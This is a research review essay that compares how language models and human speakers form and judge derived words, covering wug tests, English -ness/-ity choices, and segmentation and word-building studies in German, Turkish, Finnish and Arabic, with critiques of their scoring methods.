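With two possible answers, the expected agreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of *-ness* answers. The rate at which two speakers gave the same answer can therefore be calculated from AC1. The last two columns of this table are calculated this way and do not come from the study. The final column gives p² + (1 − p)², the rate if speakers had a general preference for each ending but ignored the individual adjective.

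| Ending | Answers with *-ness* | AC1 | Two speakers agreed | Expected if the adjective made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-ish* | 95.1% | .899 | 91% | 91% |
| *-able* | 17.7% | .587 | 71% | 71% |
| *-ive* | 39.8% | .096 | 53% | 52% |
| *-ous* | 47.5% | .054 | 53% | 50% |

The last two columns are almost identical. People's choices depended strongly on the adjective's ending and very little on the rest of the word. Most of the exceptions ended in *-ous*. For example, all 11 speakers who judged *rebelorous* chose *-ness*, and nine of 11 chose *-ity* for *indaminous*.

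People also differed in which suffix they generally preferred. After *-ous*, 13 mostly chose *-ity* and 9 mostly chose *-ness*. Those who favoured *-ity* after *-ive* also tended to favour it after *-ous* (r = .415).

This makes the majority choice a poor standard for single adjectives. If each of 11 speakers has a 39.8% chance of choosing *-ness*, the majority will choose *-ity* about three times in four, whatever the adjective. A program that always chose *-ity* after *-ive* would then score about .75, close to the type-based GCM's score. GPT-4 could score .44 just by preferring *-ness* overall, without making odd choices for particular words.

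The same figures suggest that a speaker with typical preferences would agree with the majority of 11 other speakers on roughly 55% of the adjectives with either ending. GPT-J's scores of .632 and .503 are therefore close to what another speaker might have scored. GPT-4's 42 matches out of 100 are stronger evidence of a difference from speakers, since even the upper end of their margin of error is slightly below 55%.

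These estimates are rough because they rely on averages. Hofmann and colleagues have released the speakers' answers, so researchers could calculate exactly how often each person agreed with the others. They could also test whether GPT-J gives *-ness* a higher probability for adjectives like *rebelorous* than for adjectives like *indaminous*, which would be a finer measure than the majority answer. This test would need many more than 11 speakers per adjective to be reliable.

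### Counting words or counting occurrences

Hofmann and colleagues explain the gap between people and models by the difference between types (distinct words) and tokens (occurrences of those words). Earlier research suggests that how readily people extend a pattern to new words depends on how many different words show it. On this account, *manipulativeness* gives a speaker one example of *-ness*, however often they have met it. A language model learns from every occurrence, so a few very common nouns can strongly influence its choices.

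People would have good reason to give less weight to how often a word is repeated. Baayen and colleagues point out that frequent derivatives tend to have more senses and more idiosyncratic meanings than rare ones. The more such words dominate a pattern, the less useful the pattern is for understanding or forming new words.

The main evidence is that both programs matched the speakers better when they counted types, for both *-ive* and *-ous*, whereas the GCM matched GPT-J's choices better when it counted tokens. But the difference in counting does not fully explain why GPT-J agreed with speakers less than the GCM did. On *-ous*, switching the GCM from types to tokens lowers its agreement with speakers from .640 to .520, close to GPT-J's .503. On *-ive*, the switch lowers it from .760 to .700, only about halfway to GPT-J's .632.

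Nor can counting explain why GPT-J sometimes chose *-ness* after *-able*, since both programs always chose *-ity* there, as the speakers' majority did.

The account fits GPT-4 even less well. Hofmann and colleagues argue that GPT-4 relies on token frequency more than GPT-J does, and the preprint's supplement gives its agreement with each program:

| Ending | MGL, types | MGL, tokens | GCM, types | GCM, tokens |
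|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-ive* | .400 | .480 | .440 | .500 |
| *-ous* | .680 | .760 | .640 | .800 |

Counting tokens always improves the match. The token-based GCM predicts GPT-4's choices well after *-ous*, but no better than chance after *-ive*. Either something else must determine most of GPT-4's choices after *-ive*, or the Pile must differ too much from GPT-4's undisclosed training text for the programs to predict them.

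The choice of speakers may have mattered too. The GCM differed from them most in choosing *-ness* too often after *-ous*. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that some people treat *-osity* as a single suffix, which would make it easier to use. They also note that the speakers were highly educated, while much of the Pile is informal writing from the web. People who read a lot of academic prose may know more nouns like *porosity*. If so, part of the gap reflects the words that people and models have been exposed to, rather than how they generalise from those words.

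### Familiar parts in rare words

Hofmann and colleagues also looked for a difference between types and tokens beyond suffix choice. Few people have seen the word *precancellation*, but it seems familiar because they recognise *pre-*, *cancel* and *-ation*. If a model stored words and affixes as separate units, as a mental dictionary might, recognisable parts should help it too.

The researchers used the Hoosier Lexicon, a list of 19,320 English words that people had rated for familiarity on a seven-point scale. They selected the 2,835 words that occur fewer than 10,000 times in the Pile. Using a lexical database and a program that strips affixes, they identified 1,005 of these as derivatives, leaving 1,830 without recognisable parts. They measured the probability that GPT-J assigned to each word after neutral prompts such as "The following is a word:".

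People rated the derivatives as significantly more familiar than the other words, but GPT-J gave the derivatives a significantly lower probability. Across the whole list, a word's frequency in the Pile explained 75% of the variation in GPT-J's log probabilities but only 37% of the variation in people's ratings. The derivatives were slightly rarer on average (4,094 occurrences against 4,285), and Hofmann and colleagues attribute the lower probabilities partly to this difference.

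This test shows that GPT-J's probabilities follow frequency closely, but its training rewards that. A model that predicts text well should give a rare word a low probability even if it recognises every part. The human participants instead rated how familiar a word seemed, and someone can find *precancellation* familiar without expecting it to be the next word in a sentence. Derivatives also tend to take more tokens than simple words, which may lower their probabilities.

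In Ravindran's interview *Q & As with Janet Pierrehumbert*, Pierrehumbert, one of the researchers, makes the much stronger claim that language models cannot spot known words inside complex words and have no mental dictionary. The familiarity test does not establish this. In the experiments with invented drug names, a real affix changed how models interpreted a word they had never seen, so at least some models can use a familiar part of an unfamiliar word. A fairer test would have people and models do the same task, such as deciding whether *precancellation* is a possible English word or explaining what it means.

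### Wug tests in other languages

Two other studies compare models with speakers of several languages, though neither provides much evidence about derivation. In *Morphology Matters*, Dang, Raviv and Galke (2024) adapted 23 of Berko's questions for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 translated the questions into six languages. Linguistically trained native speakers then corrected the translations and changed the invented words to fit each language's sounds.

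The same experts rated every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it followed the rules of their language. Ratings of 4 and 5 counted as correct. A rating of 3 counted only if the expert would have given the same answer as the model.

| Language | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 87% | 91% |
| French | 52% | 87% |
| Spanish | 78% | 70% |
| Romanian | 56% | 65% |
| Portuguese | 56% | 74% |
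| German | 66% | 62% |

Dang and colleagues do not give a separate score for derived words. Since only three of Berko's cards test derivation, the percentages mainly reflect inflection. The four kinds of error Dang and colleagues describe also concern inflection. Models left a word unchanged, chose the wrong ending, used an English ending (*binged* in Vietnamese) or inflected a similar real word. An example of the last kind is *Tassen*, the plural of German *Tasse* ("cup"), given for the invented noun *tass*.

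Accuracy was lower in languages whose word forms are harder to predict, while a language's share of GPT-3's training text made no significant difference. But the first result may depend heavily on Vietnamese, which has by far the lowest score for this kind of complexity. Vietnamese has no affixes, so leaving the word unchanged is often correct. Accuracy shows no clear trend among the other five languages. For most languages, the scores also depend on a single expert's judgement.

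Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*. They tested ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Grok 3, DeepSeek, Mistral and BERT in English, Spanish, Greek and Catalan, and gave the same items to 40 native speakers of each language. All 30 items per language tested the plural of an invented noun, so the study did not cover derivation.

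BERT failed almost completely, but the other models were about as accurate as people overall. They did best in Spanish, where four of them were always correct, followed by English, Greek and Catalan. A language's number of speakers predicted this order better than its grammatical complexity did. Spanish and Catalan provide the most persuasive evidence, because they have almost the same complexity score (.413 and .421) but Spanish has about 60 times as many speakers.

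But with only four languages, many other differences could produce the same ranking. Pantelidou and colleagues also report that complexity and community size interact, with greater complexity predicting higher accuracy among languages with similar numbers of speakers. A model with two predictors, their interaction and a baseline has four adjustable values, which is enough to fit the averages of any four languages. They also use the number of speakers as a proxy for the amount of training text, which they acknowledge can mislead, since Basque has far fewer speakers than Swahili but six times as many Wikipedia articles.

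The human scores in English show a problem with using a fixed answer key. Native speakers were only 84.8% accurate, significantly below the models. Some of their errors were typing mistakes or irrelevant answers such as "yes". But the key also rejected *sungi* as the plural of *sungus*, although both people and models produced it, presumably by analogy with words like *fungus*. A model can therefore score higher than people by producing regular forms more often than they do. Berko would have accepted *sungi* if adults used it.

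### Well-formed words and human-like choices

Dang and colleagues count an answer as correct if it follows the rules of the language, while in the *PNAS* study it must be the form that most speakers prefer. The two standards usually agree when a pattern has one regular outcome, as with *zibber*, but they differ when affixes compete. For example, *pepulativity* and *pepulativeness* are both possible English nouns, so a model choosing between them at random would always produce a well-formed word but match the majority only half the time.

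GPT-4's score of .400 on *-ous* therefore does not mean that 60% of its answers were bad English. A model could also form every plural correctly without sharing speakers' preferences between *-ity* and *-ness*. Matching those preferences matters less for a writing assistant than producing acceptable English, but it matters for anyone who wants to use a language model as a theory of how people form words.

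Research on Spanish verbs applies the second standard to inflection. Some verbs have a special stem in the first person singular and throughout the present subjunctive, as in *pongo* and *ponga* from *poner* ("put"). *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025) compared people's preferences on individual invented verbs with those of small transformers trained on three different mixtures of verbs with and without this pattern. The highest rank correlation was only .25, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

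*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar difference in the placement of adjectives. English speakers avoid putting adjectives like *asleep* before a noun, as in "the asleep child", and do the same, though less strongly, with invented adjectives of this kind. The models either showed no such tendency or preferred the position that people avoid. The models may have failed to recognise that the invented words belonged with *asleep*, rather than failed to extend the pattern to them.

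Some evidence also comes from newer models, though it concerns how they coin words and not how they choose between competing affixes. *KoAGE* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Flash on recent Korean words and compared how each model formed a word with how people had formed it. Given the parts of the real word, Gemini 3 Flash used the same type of formation, such as a blend or an abbreviation, for 90.9% of a set of 22 words. Given only a description of the concept, the proprietary models matched the human type 43.1% of the time on average, and the open models 44.5%. Blends made up 45% of the words the models coined from descriptions. Abbreviations made up 7.2%, compared with 16% of the human words.

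## Asking chat models to segment, build and judge complex words

In wug tests, a model produces a new word or chooses between two. Since 2024, researchers have also asked chat models to split complex words into parts, build them from a list of affixes, and judge whether a given word is possible. Four such studies cover nine languages. Three conclude that the models lack rules, or anything like a speaker's command of them, while the fourth finds that GPT-4 and GPT-4o apply Arabic word patterns almost perfectly. All four score written answers, so a wrong answer may result from a misread question or a good analysis in the wrong notation, rather than from a lack of knowledge about how the word is built.

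### Finding the parts of a word

In *Analyzing the Understanding of Morphologically Complex Words in Large Language Models*, Weller-Di Marco and Fraser (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on German, which builds long words by derivation and by compounding (joining whole words). In one task, the model had to name the verb shared by two long nouns, such as *Beschwerdebriefbeantworter* (someone who answers letters of complaint) and *Anfragenbeantwortung* (the answering of enquiries). Finding the verb here, *beantworten* ("answer"), meant undoing two derivations, one with *-er* and one with *-ung*.

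GPT-3.5 got 334 of 350 pairs right when prompted for the shared "verb stem", but 143 when prompted for the shared "word stem". Most of the other answers to the second prompt were a related noun (115) or the stem without the verb's ending (86). Weller-Di Marco and Fraser point out that the model had still found what the two words share.

The wording of the prompt mattered just as much for compounds. The head of a German compound is its last noun, so a *Bebauungsplan* ("development plan") is a kind of *Plan*. When asked for "the head noun of" each of 300 compounds, GPT-3.5 named it 119 times and defined the compound instead 82 times. When the prompt added that the item was a compound, it got 269 right. On 300 compounds made by pairing nouns at random, such as *Phonetiktoaster* ("phonetics toaster"), the same change raised the score from 101 to 264. Memory can't explain this result, because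 the model had almost certainly never seen most of these words. Tested with only the first prompt, GPT-3.5 would have seemed to know little about compounds.

Other tasks asked it to change a word:

| Task | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| remove the diminutive | *Grundschulstühlchen* to *Grundschulstuhl* ("primary school chair") | 235 of 300 |
| form the diminutive | *Schönwetterwolke* to *Schönwetterwölkchen* ("fair-weather cloud") | 213 of 300 |
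| remove negation from an adjective | *seniorenunfreundlich* ("unfriendly to the elderly") to *seniorenfreundlich* | 118 of 137 |
| remove negation from a noun | same pattern, with *-keit* or *-heit* | 75 of 81 |

Some of the diminutive errors are incorrectly formed words. For *Tannenwald* ("pine forest"), GPT-3.5 wrote *Tännchenwäldchen*, adding the diminutive suffix *-chen* to both nouns. The negation errors are milder, since 13 of the 19 wrong answers for adjectives were synonyms of the right word.

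Temesgen, Di Marco and Fraser (2025) set GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) the harder task of dividing a derived word into all its parts and labelling each one in *Extracting Linguistic Information from Large Language Models*. For *Trocknungsvorgangs* ("of the drying process"), the expected answer was the verb *trocknen* ("dry"), the noun suffix *-ung* and the noun *Vorgang* ("process"). The test covered 3,000 words each in English, French, German and Polish and 397 in Latvian, with further sets for German and Amharic based on more detailed analyses. Prompts contained up to ten solved examples.

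GPT-4o did better than Llama overall, but neither did well. In the five-language test, accuracy on adjectives nearly doubled with three examples instead of none, but GPT-4o hardly improved with more. English and French nouns were among the easiest to segment, but accuracy dropped by 10% when the labels also had to be correct. In the detailed German test, going from five examples to ten raised labelling accuracy by 13% for GPT-4o and 23% for Llama. In Amharic, both models scored at or near zero without examples, and GPT-4o reached only 36% on verbs when given ten examples.

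Temesgen and colleagues see strong evidence here that the models fail to learn the underlying structure of words.

Another possible explanation for the German gains is that the five extra examples showed the models which notation the researchers wanted, since so few examples can teach a model very little about German. For example, the answer key lists verbs in the infinitive, so *trocknen* counts as correct but *trockn* does not. With more examples, both models gave the infinitive twice as often.

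Notation is a less convincing explanation for Amharic. Each Amharic character stands for a consonant and a vowel together, so the boundary between two parts of a word often falls inside a character. The parts also change form when they join. The word for "if it hasn't made you laugh" has six parts, including "if", "not", "it" and "you". GPT-4o found the verb but copied the prefixes as written instead of restoring their underlying forms. Llama found the negation but missed the verb. Most of these parts are not derivational, so the Amharic scores reflect much more than knowledge of derivation.

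### Answer keys that reject good answers

Temesgen and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if every part matched an accepted analysis. This is a problem because linguists often disagree about where to stop dividing a word.

They list four analyses of their English example, *unresolvability*. Two divide *resolve* into *re-* and *solve*, although resolving a dispute does not mean solving it again. The two that separate *-able* from *-ity* label *-able* as a noun. A model that gave the textbook analysis, with *-able* as an adjective suffix, would match none of the four.

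Exact matching gives a partly correct segmentation the same score as a nonsensical one. For the German word *Größenänderungen* ("changes in size"), the answer key lists *Größe* ("size"), *ändern* ("change") and *-ung*, while GPT-4o answered *groß* ("big"), *-en*, *änder* and *-ung*. GPT-4o's *änder* is the verb stem that appears in the word, and *Größe* does come from *groß*. Only the suffix *-en* is clearly a mistake, because the *e* belongs to *Größe* and the *n* links the two nouns.

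Temesgen and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic analysers sometimes divide words too much or too little, and they accept alternative analyses for some words. They also calculated partial-credit scores, which were higher for both German and Amharic in every setting, but they argue that partial credit is not enough because a proper analysis needs all the parts. That standard is reasonable for using a model to annotate words but too strict for finding out whether a model knows anything about their structure.

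Sorting the errors by hand would help, as Weller-Di Marco and Fraser did after asking GPT-3.5 to divide 150 compounds into nouns. Only 90 answers matched the answer key exactly, but another 39 were reasonable, usually because the model had left an established noun like *Notarzt* ("emergency physician") whole. Counting these raises the score from 60% to 86%.

### Building words from a list of affixes

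*Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Circi and colleagues, 2025) uses Turkish and Finnish, which can attach many suffixes to one root, to test two abilities. Productivity usually means how readily speakers use an affix, but here it means the ability to produce new, well-formed combinations of a word's meaningful parts. Systematicity is the ability to understand different combinations of the same parts consistently.

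In the productivity task, a model must build a word from a root and a shuffled list of affixes. For example, it should combine *kişi* ("person") with the suffixes *-ler*, *-lik* and *-in* to form *kişiliklerin* ("of the personalities"), not *kişilerlikin*. In the nonce version, the root is *nisi*, and the prompt explains that *nisi* means *kişi*.

The researchers tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash and several versions of Qwen 2.5 and Aya 23 on 1,049 Turkish words, with five solved examples in each prompt. GPT-4 scored highest, with 54.2% on real roots and 43.9% on nonce roots. Most of the other models did no better than a program that put the affixes in random order, which scored about 25% because words with a single affix have only one possible order. Two native speakers, who each answered a sample of the items, averaged 97.1% and 95.0%.

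| Number of affixes | GPT-4, real roots | GPT-4, nonce roots | Speakers, real roots | Speakers, nonce roots | Implied accuracy per affix, GPT-4, real roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0% | 96.7% | 100% | 100% | .96 |
| 2 | 85.3% | 72.0% | 100% | 95% | .92 |
| 3 | 66.0% | 55.5% | 100% | 95% | .87 |
| 4 | 43.7% | 37.3% | 100% | 100% | .81 |
| 5 | 40.0% | 23.9% | 100% | 95% | .83 |
| 6 | 28.0% | 11.6% | 90% | 100% | .81 |
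| 7 | 20.6% | 10.1% | 90% | 80% | .80 |

Ismayilzada and colleagues emphasise the steep fall. The last column, which does not come from the study, shows that much of it follows from simple arithmetic. If a model handles each of n affixes correctly with probability q, and its errors are independent, then

word accuracy = qⁿ

From four affixes onwards, q stays close to .8, so a steady error rate of about one affix in five would produce roughly the observed decline. Under the crude assumption of independence, then, the scores don't show GPT-4 getting much worse at each step as words get longer. GPT-4 still scores far below speakers, whose implied accuracy per affix is above .98 even for real roots with seven affixes.

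GPT-4 also did better than chance. Seven different affixes can appear in 5,040 orders, so a random order would be right about 0.02% of the time. However, its success on nonce roots is weaker evidence of generalisation than it seems, because the prompt defines the nonce root by giving the real one. A model could therefore recall *kişiliklerin* and replace *kişi* with *nisi*.

Ismayilzada and colleagues examined 178 wrong answers for real roots and found only 31% ungrammatical. Most of the others were valid Turkish words that broke the instructions, often by including an affix that was not on the list. For nonce roots, 79% of 185 wrong answers were ungrammatical. The nonce errors support the conclusion that GPT-4 had trouble with word formation, while many of the errors on real roots may reflect a tendency to write familiar words. Giving the affixes in the correct order raised scores by up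 to 20%, which suggests that the models understood the task and that much of the difficulty lay in ordering the affixes.

The Finnish results are similar but harder to interpret. GPT-4 scored 44.2% on real roots and 34.4% on nonce roots, compared with 85.0% and 83.3% for speakers. Speakers got only 60% right on the ten items with real roots and five affixes. Some of the Finnish "affixes" are whole nouns, such as *motivaatio* ("motivation"), so the task includes compounding.

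The items in both languages mix derivation with inflection. In *kişiliklerin*, only *-lik* is derivational, while *-ler* marks the plural and *-in* the genitive. The study gives no separate score for derivational affixes, so GPT-4 might have handled them better or worse than inflectional ones.

### Roots and patterns in Arabic

Arabic forms many words by fitting the consonants of a root into a pattern. The root *k-t-b* ("write") and the pattern *mafʿūl* give *maktūb* ("written"). As with Tagalog *sumulat*, the root's letters are often not adjacent, so no single token can hold them.

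In *Morphemes Without Borders*, Alakeel, Qwaider and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a root and a pattern and asked for the word. They used 130 real root-pattern combinations, covering 13 patterns, and 100 combinations of 20 nonce roots with five of those patterns. The third column of the table averages the real-root results over the same five patterns, which makes the comparison with nonce roots fairer. All scores come from English prompts with one solved example.

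| Model | Real roots, 13 patterns | Real roots, the 5 shared patterns | Nonce roots, 5 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-4 | 95% | 100% | 92% |
| ALLaM | 67% | 70% | 20% |
| Fanar | 57% | 68% | 52% |
| Cohere | 44% | 60% | 29% |
| Qwen 3 | 43% | 40% | 30% |
| Llama 3 | 26% | 24% | 10% |

Alakeel and colleagues conclude that the two models designed for Arabic, ALLaM and Fanar, fail to generalise to nonce roots and rely on memorised words. Their results support this for ALLaM, which sometimes replaced the nonce word with a real one, such as *nāfiʿ* ("useful") for *nifāgh*. Fanar, however, kept about three quarters of its accuracy when the roots were new, although it was much less accurate than GPT-4 throughout. Without the solved example, it scored only 14% on nonce roots, so part of its difficulty must have been with the instructions.

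GPT-4o's 97% is the best evidence in these four studies that a chat model can apply a general operation to an unfamiliar base, because the model cannot have stored the answers and the operation works for any three consonants. But the prompt supplies the rule. Arabic grammarians write patterns with the placeholder consonants *f*, *ʿ* and *l*, so the model only has to replace these with the consonants of the root. As in the task of writing *un*, a space and an adjective, it can succeed without information about what the pattern means or which roots take it.

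Alakeel and colleagues' main conclusion is that a tokenizer's alignment with morphology is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to form words. GPT-4's tokenizer splits Arabic news text into four tokens per word and keeps 33% of meaningful parts whole, while ALLaM's uses 1.2 tokens per word and keeps 84% whole. GPT-4 was still far more accurate on nonce roots, and no measure of alignment consistently predicted accuracy across the seven models.

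GPT-4 is good evidence that tokens do not need to align with the parts of words. Very short tokens may help in a task that involves moving single consonants. The evidence that alignment is not sufficient is weaker, because none of the tokenizers was well aligned. ALLaM's tokenizer keeps parts whole mainly by leaving words uncut, and it finds only 6% of the boundaries between parts. Fanar's was designed with morphology in mind but finds only 21%, compared with 92% for a dedicated Arabic analyser. The models also differ in size, training data and ability to follow instructions. Training the same model with two tokenizers would isolate the tokenizer's effect, and Alakeel and colleagues recommend such controlled experiments.

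### Judging whether a word is possible

The strongest claim that a chat model lacks derivational rules comes from Weller-Di Marco and Fraser, who asked GPT-3.5 whether individual German adjectives in *-bar* exist and, if so, what they mean. Like English *-able*, the suffix normally attaches to verbs that take an object, so *faltbar* ("foldable") is a word and *hustbar* ("coughable") is not.

| Items | Example | Accepted |
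|---|---|---|
| valid adjectives | *faltbar* | 30 of 30 |
| verbs without an object | *hustbar* | 19 of 20 |
| suffixes in the wrong order | *Knetkeitbar* ("knead-ity-able") | 13 of 30 |
| meaningless stack of affixes | *Ungeknetbarlichkeit* | 29 of 30 |

GPT-3.5 explained *hustbar* as describing something that can be coughed. When it accepted words like *Ungeknetbarlichkeit*, it usually repeated them without *-lich*. Weller-Di Marco and Fraser suggest that it interprets the parts it recognises and has no formal knowledge of the rules. They are more cautious in their discussion, where they say it is unclear whether the model uses rules or shortcuts.

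The caution is justified because the prompt asks whether a word exists, not whether it is possible in German, and also requesting a meaning may bias the model towards accepting it. GPT-3.5 rejected just over half of the words with swapped suffixes and just over half of those like *ungeknetbarlich*, but accepted nearly all the other invalid words. Its answers are therefore weak evidence about the restriction on *-bar* in particular. Adding well-formed adjectives that nobody uses would separate knowledge of the rule from knowledge of which words exist. The restriction also has exceptions, such as *unsinkbar* ("unsinkable"), so speakers who follow it have not learned an absolute ban.

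GPT-4 showed the opposite bias in the systematicity task of Ismayilzada and colleagues. For each root and set of affixes, it had to judge one correct word and up to four similar words with the affixes in the wrong order, answering "yes" or "no" to each. An item counted towards the coherence score only if all the answers were right.

On Finnish nonce roots, GPT-4's coherence was 2.7% with one solved example, 39.8% with three and 50.6% with five, compared with 75.8% for speakers. With one example, its F1 score was 42.2, barely above the 40.7 of a program that always answers "no", so it must have rejected nearly every word. Its score for building words from nonce roots hardly changed between one example and five, rising from 31.5% to 34.4%. The extra examples probably changed how GPT-4 understood the question, since four examples can't have taught it much Finnish and a word with an invented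 root is, in one sense, not a correct Finnish word.

GPT-4 also rejected *bağırsak* as a form of the Turkish verb *bağır* ("shout") because the same string is the word for "intestine".

The gap in the Turkish results is harder to explain away. With five examples, GPT-4's coherence was 76.6% on real roots and 51.4% on nonce roots, while speakers scored 95.7% and 97.9%. But GPT-4's nonce score was lowest for words with a single suffix (31.3%), and most of those errors were again rejections of valid words. A bias against invented roots would produce that pattern even if GPT-4 handled the suffixes correctly.

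### Asking a model and measuring its probabilities

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) studied the difference between what a model has learned and what it reports. A researcher can directly compare the probabilities a model assigns to *are* and *is* after "The keys to the cabinet", or quote the phrase and ask the model which word is likely to come next. The second method also requires the model to report on its own predictions, which it may do badly.

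Hu and Levy compared prompting with direct measurement of a model's probabilities in six models (three versions of Flan-T5 and three of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5). The tasks were predicting words and judging plausibility and grammar. Direct measurement generally gave similar or better results. The less a question resembled ordinary word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the model's own probabilities. Comparing two similar sentences also revealed more than judging one sentence alone. Hu and Levy conclude that failure on a prompted question is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a generalisation.

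The question about *hustbar* is an isolated judgement far removed from word prediction, so it is the kind of test their results give most reason to distrust. For an open model, a direct test would put verb stems into sentences that need an adjective and calculate

Δ = mean log P(*-bar* | verb with an object) − mean log P(*-bar* | verb without an object)

using verbs of similar frequency that the tokenizer splits in similar ways. A clearly positive Δ for verbs whose *-bar* adjective is absent from the training text would show that the model had learned the restriction, even if it told users that *hustbar* exists. A Δ near zero would be much better evidence for the conclusion of Weller-Di Marco and Fraser than the written answers are. None of the four prompting studies measured probabilities.

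Hu and Levy's argument is limited because they did not test derivation and their models date from 2022 or earlier. Later chat models' answers may reflect their knowledge more accurately. The argument also applies less to building words than to describing them. When GPT-4 writes an ungrammatical Turkish word, it has failed to use the suffixes correctly, even if it can describe them. Such errors are better evidence of a real weakness than a badly labelled segmentation or a wrong "yes".

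Models can also describe a pattern correctly without following it. In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 19 of 20 invented adjectives of the *asleep* type as restricted, and DeepSeek V4-Flash classified all 20 correctly. Yet the models, unlike people, did not avoid placing such adjectives before a noun. Their classifications make it less likely that they simply failed to recognise the type, although they may have relied on the initial *a-* when classifying the words.

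### Models released in 2026

A search in December 2026 found no study that asked a model released that year to segment, build or judge derived words in these ways. The nearest results concern inflection. *YallaMorph* (Reda, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on more than 600,000 Arabic items. Each item gives a dictionary word and a set of grammatical features, and the model must produce the matching form. Rare forms and forms with attached pronouns or prepositions remained especially difficult. *MORFES* (2026) separately tests how well open models, including one based on Qwen3.6-27B, recognize and produce Greek inflected forms.

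YallaMorph also includes requests for forms that cannot exist, to which the right answer is that there is no such form. A derivational version could ask for the *-bar* adjective of *husten* ("cough") and let the model decline, so the prompt would not have to show the word and ask whether it exists. The Turkish, Finnish and Arabic test sets are public, so repeating those experiments on current models would be easy. The nonce roots would have to be new, but Ismayilzada and colleagues generate theirs automatically.
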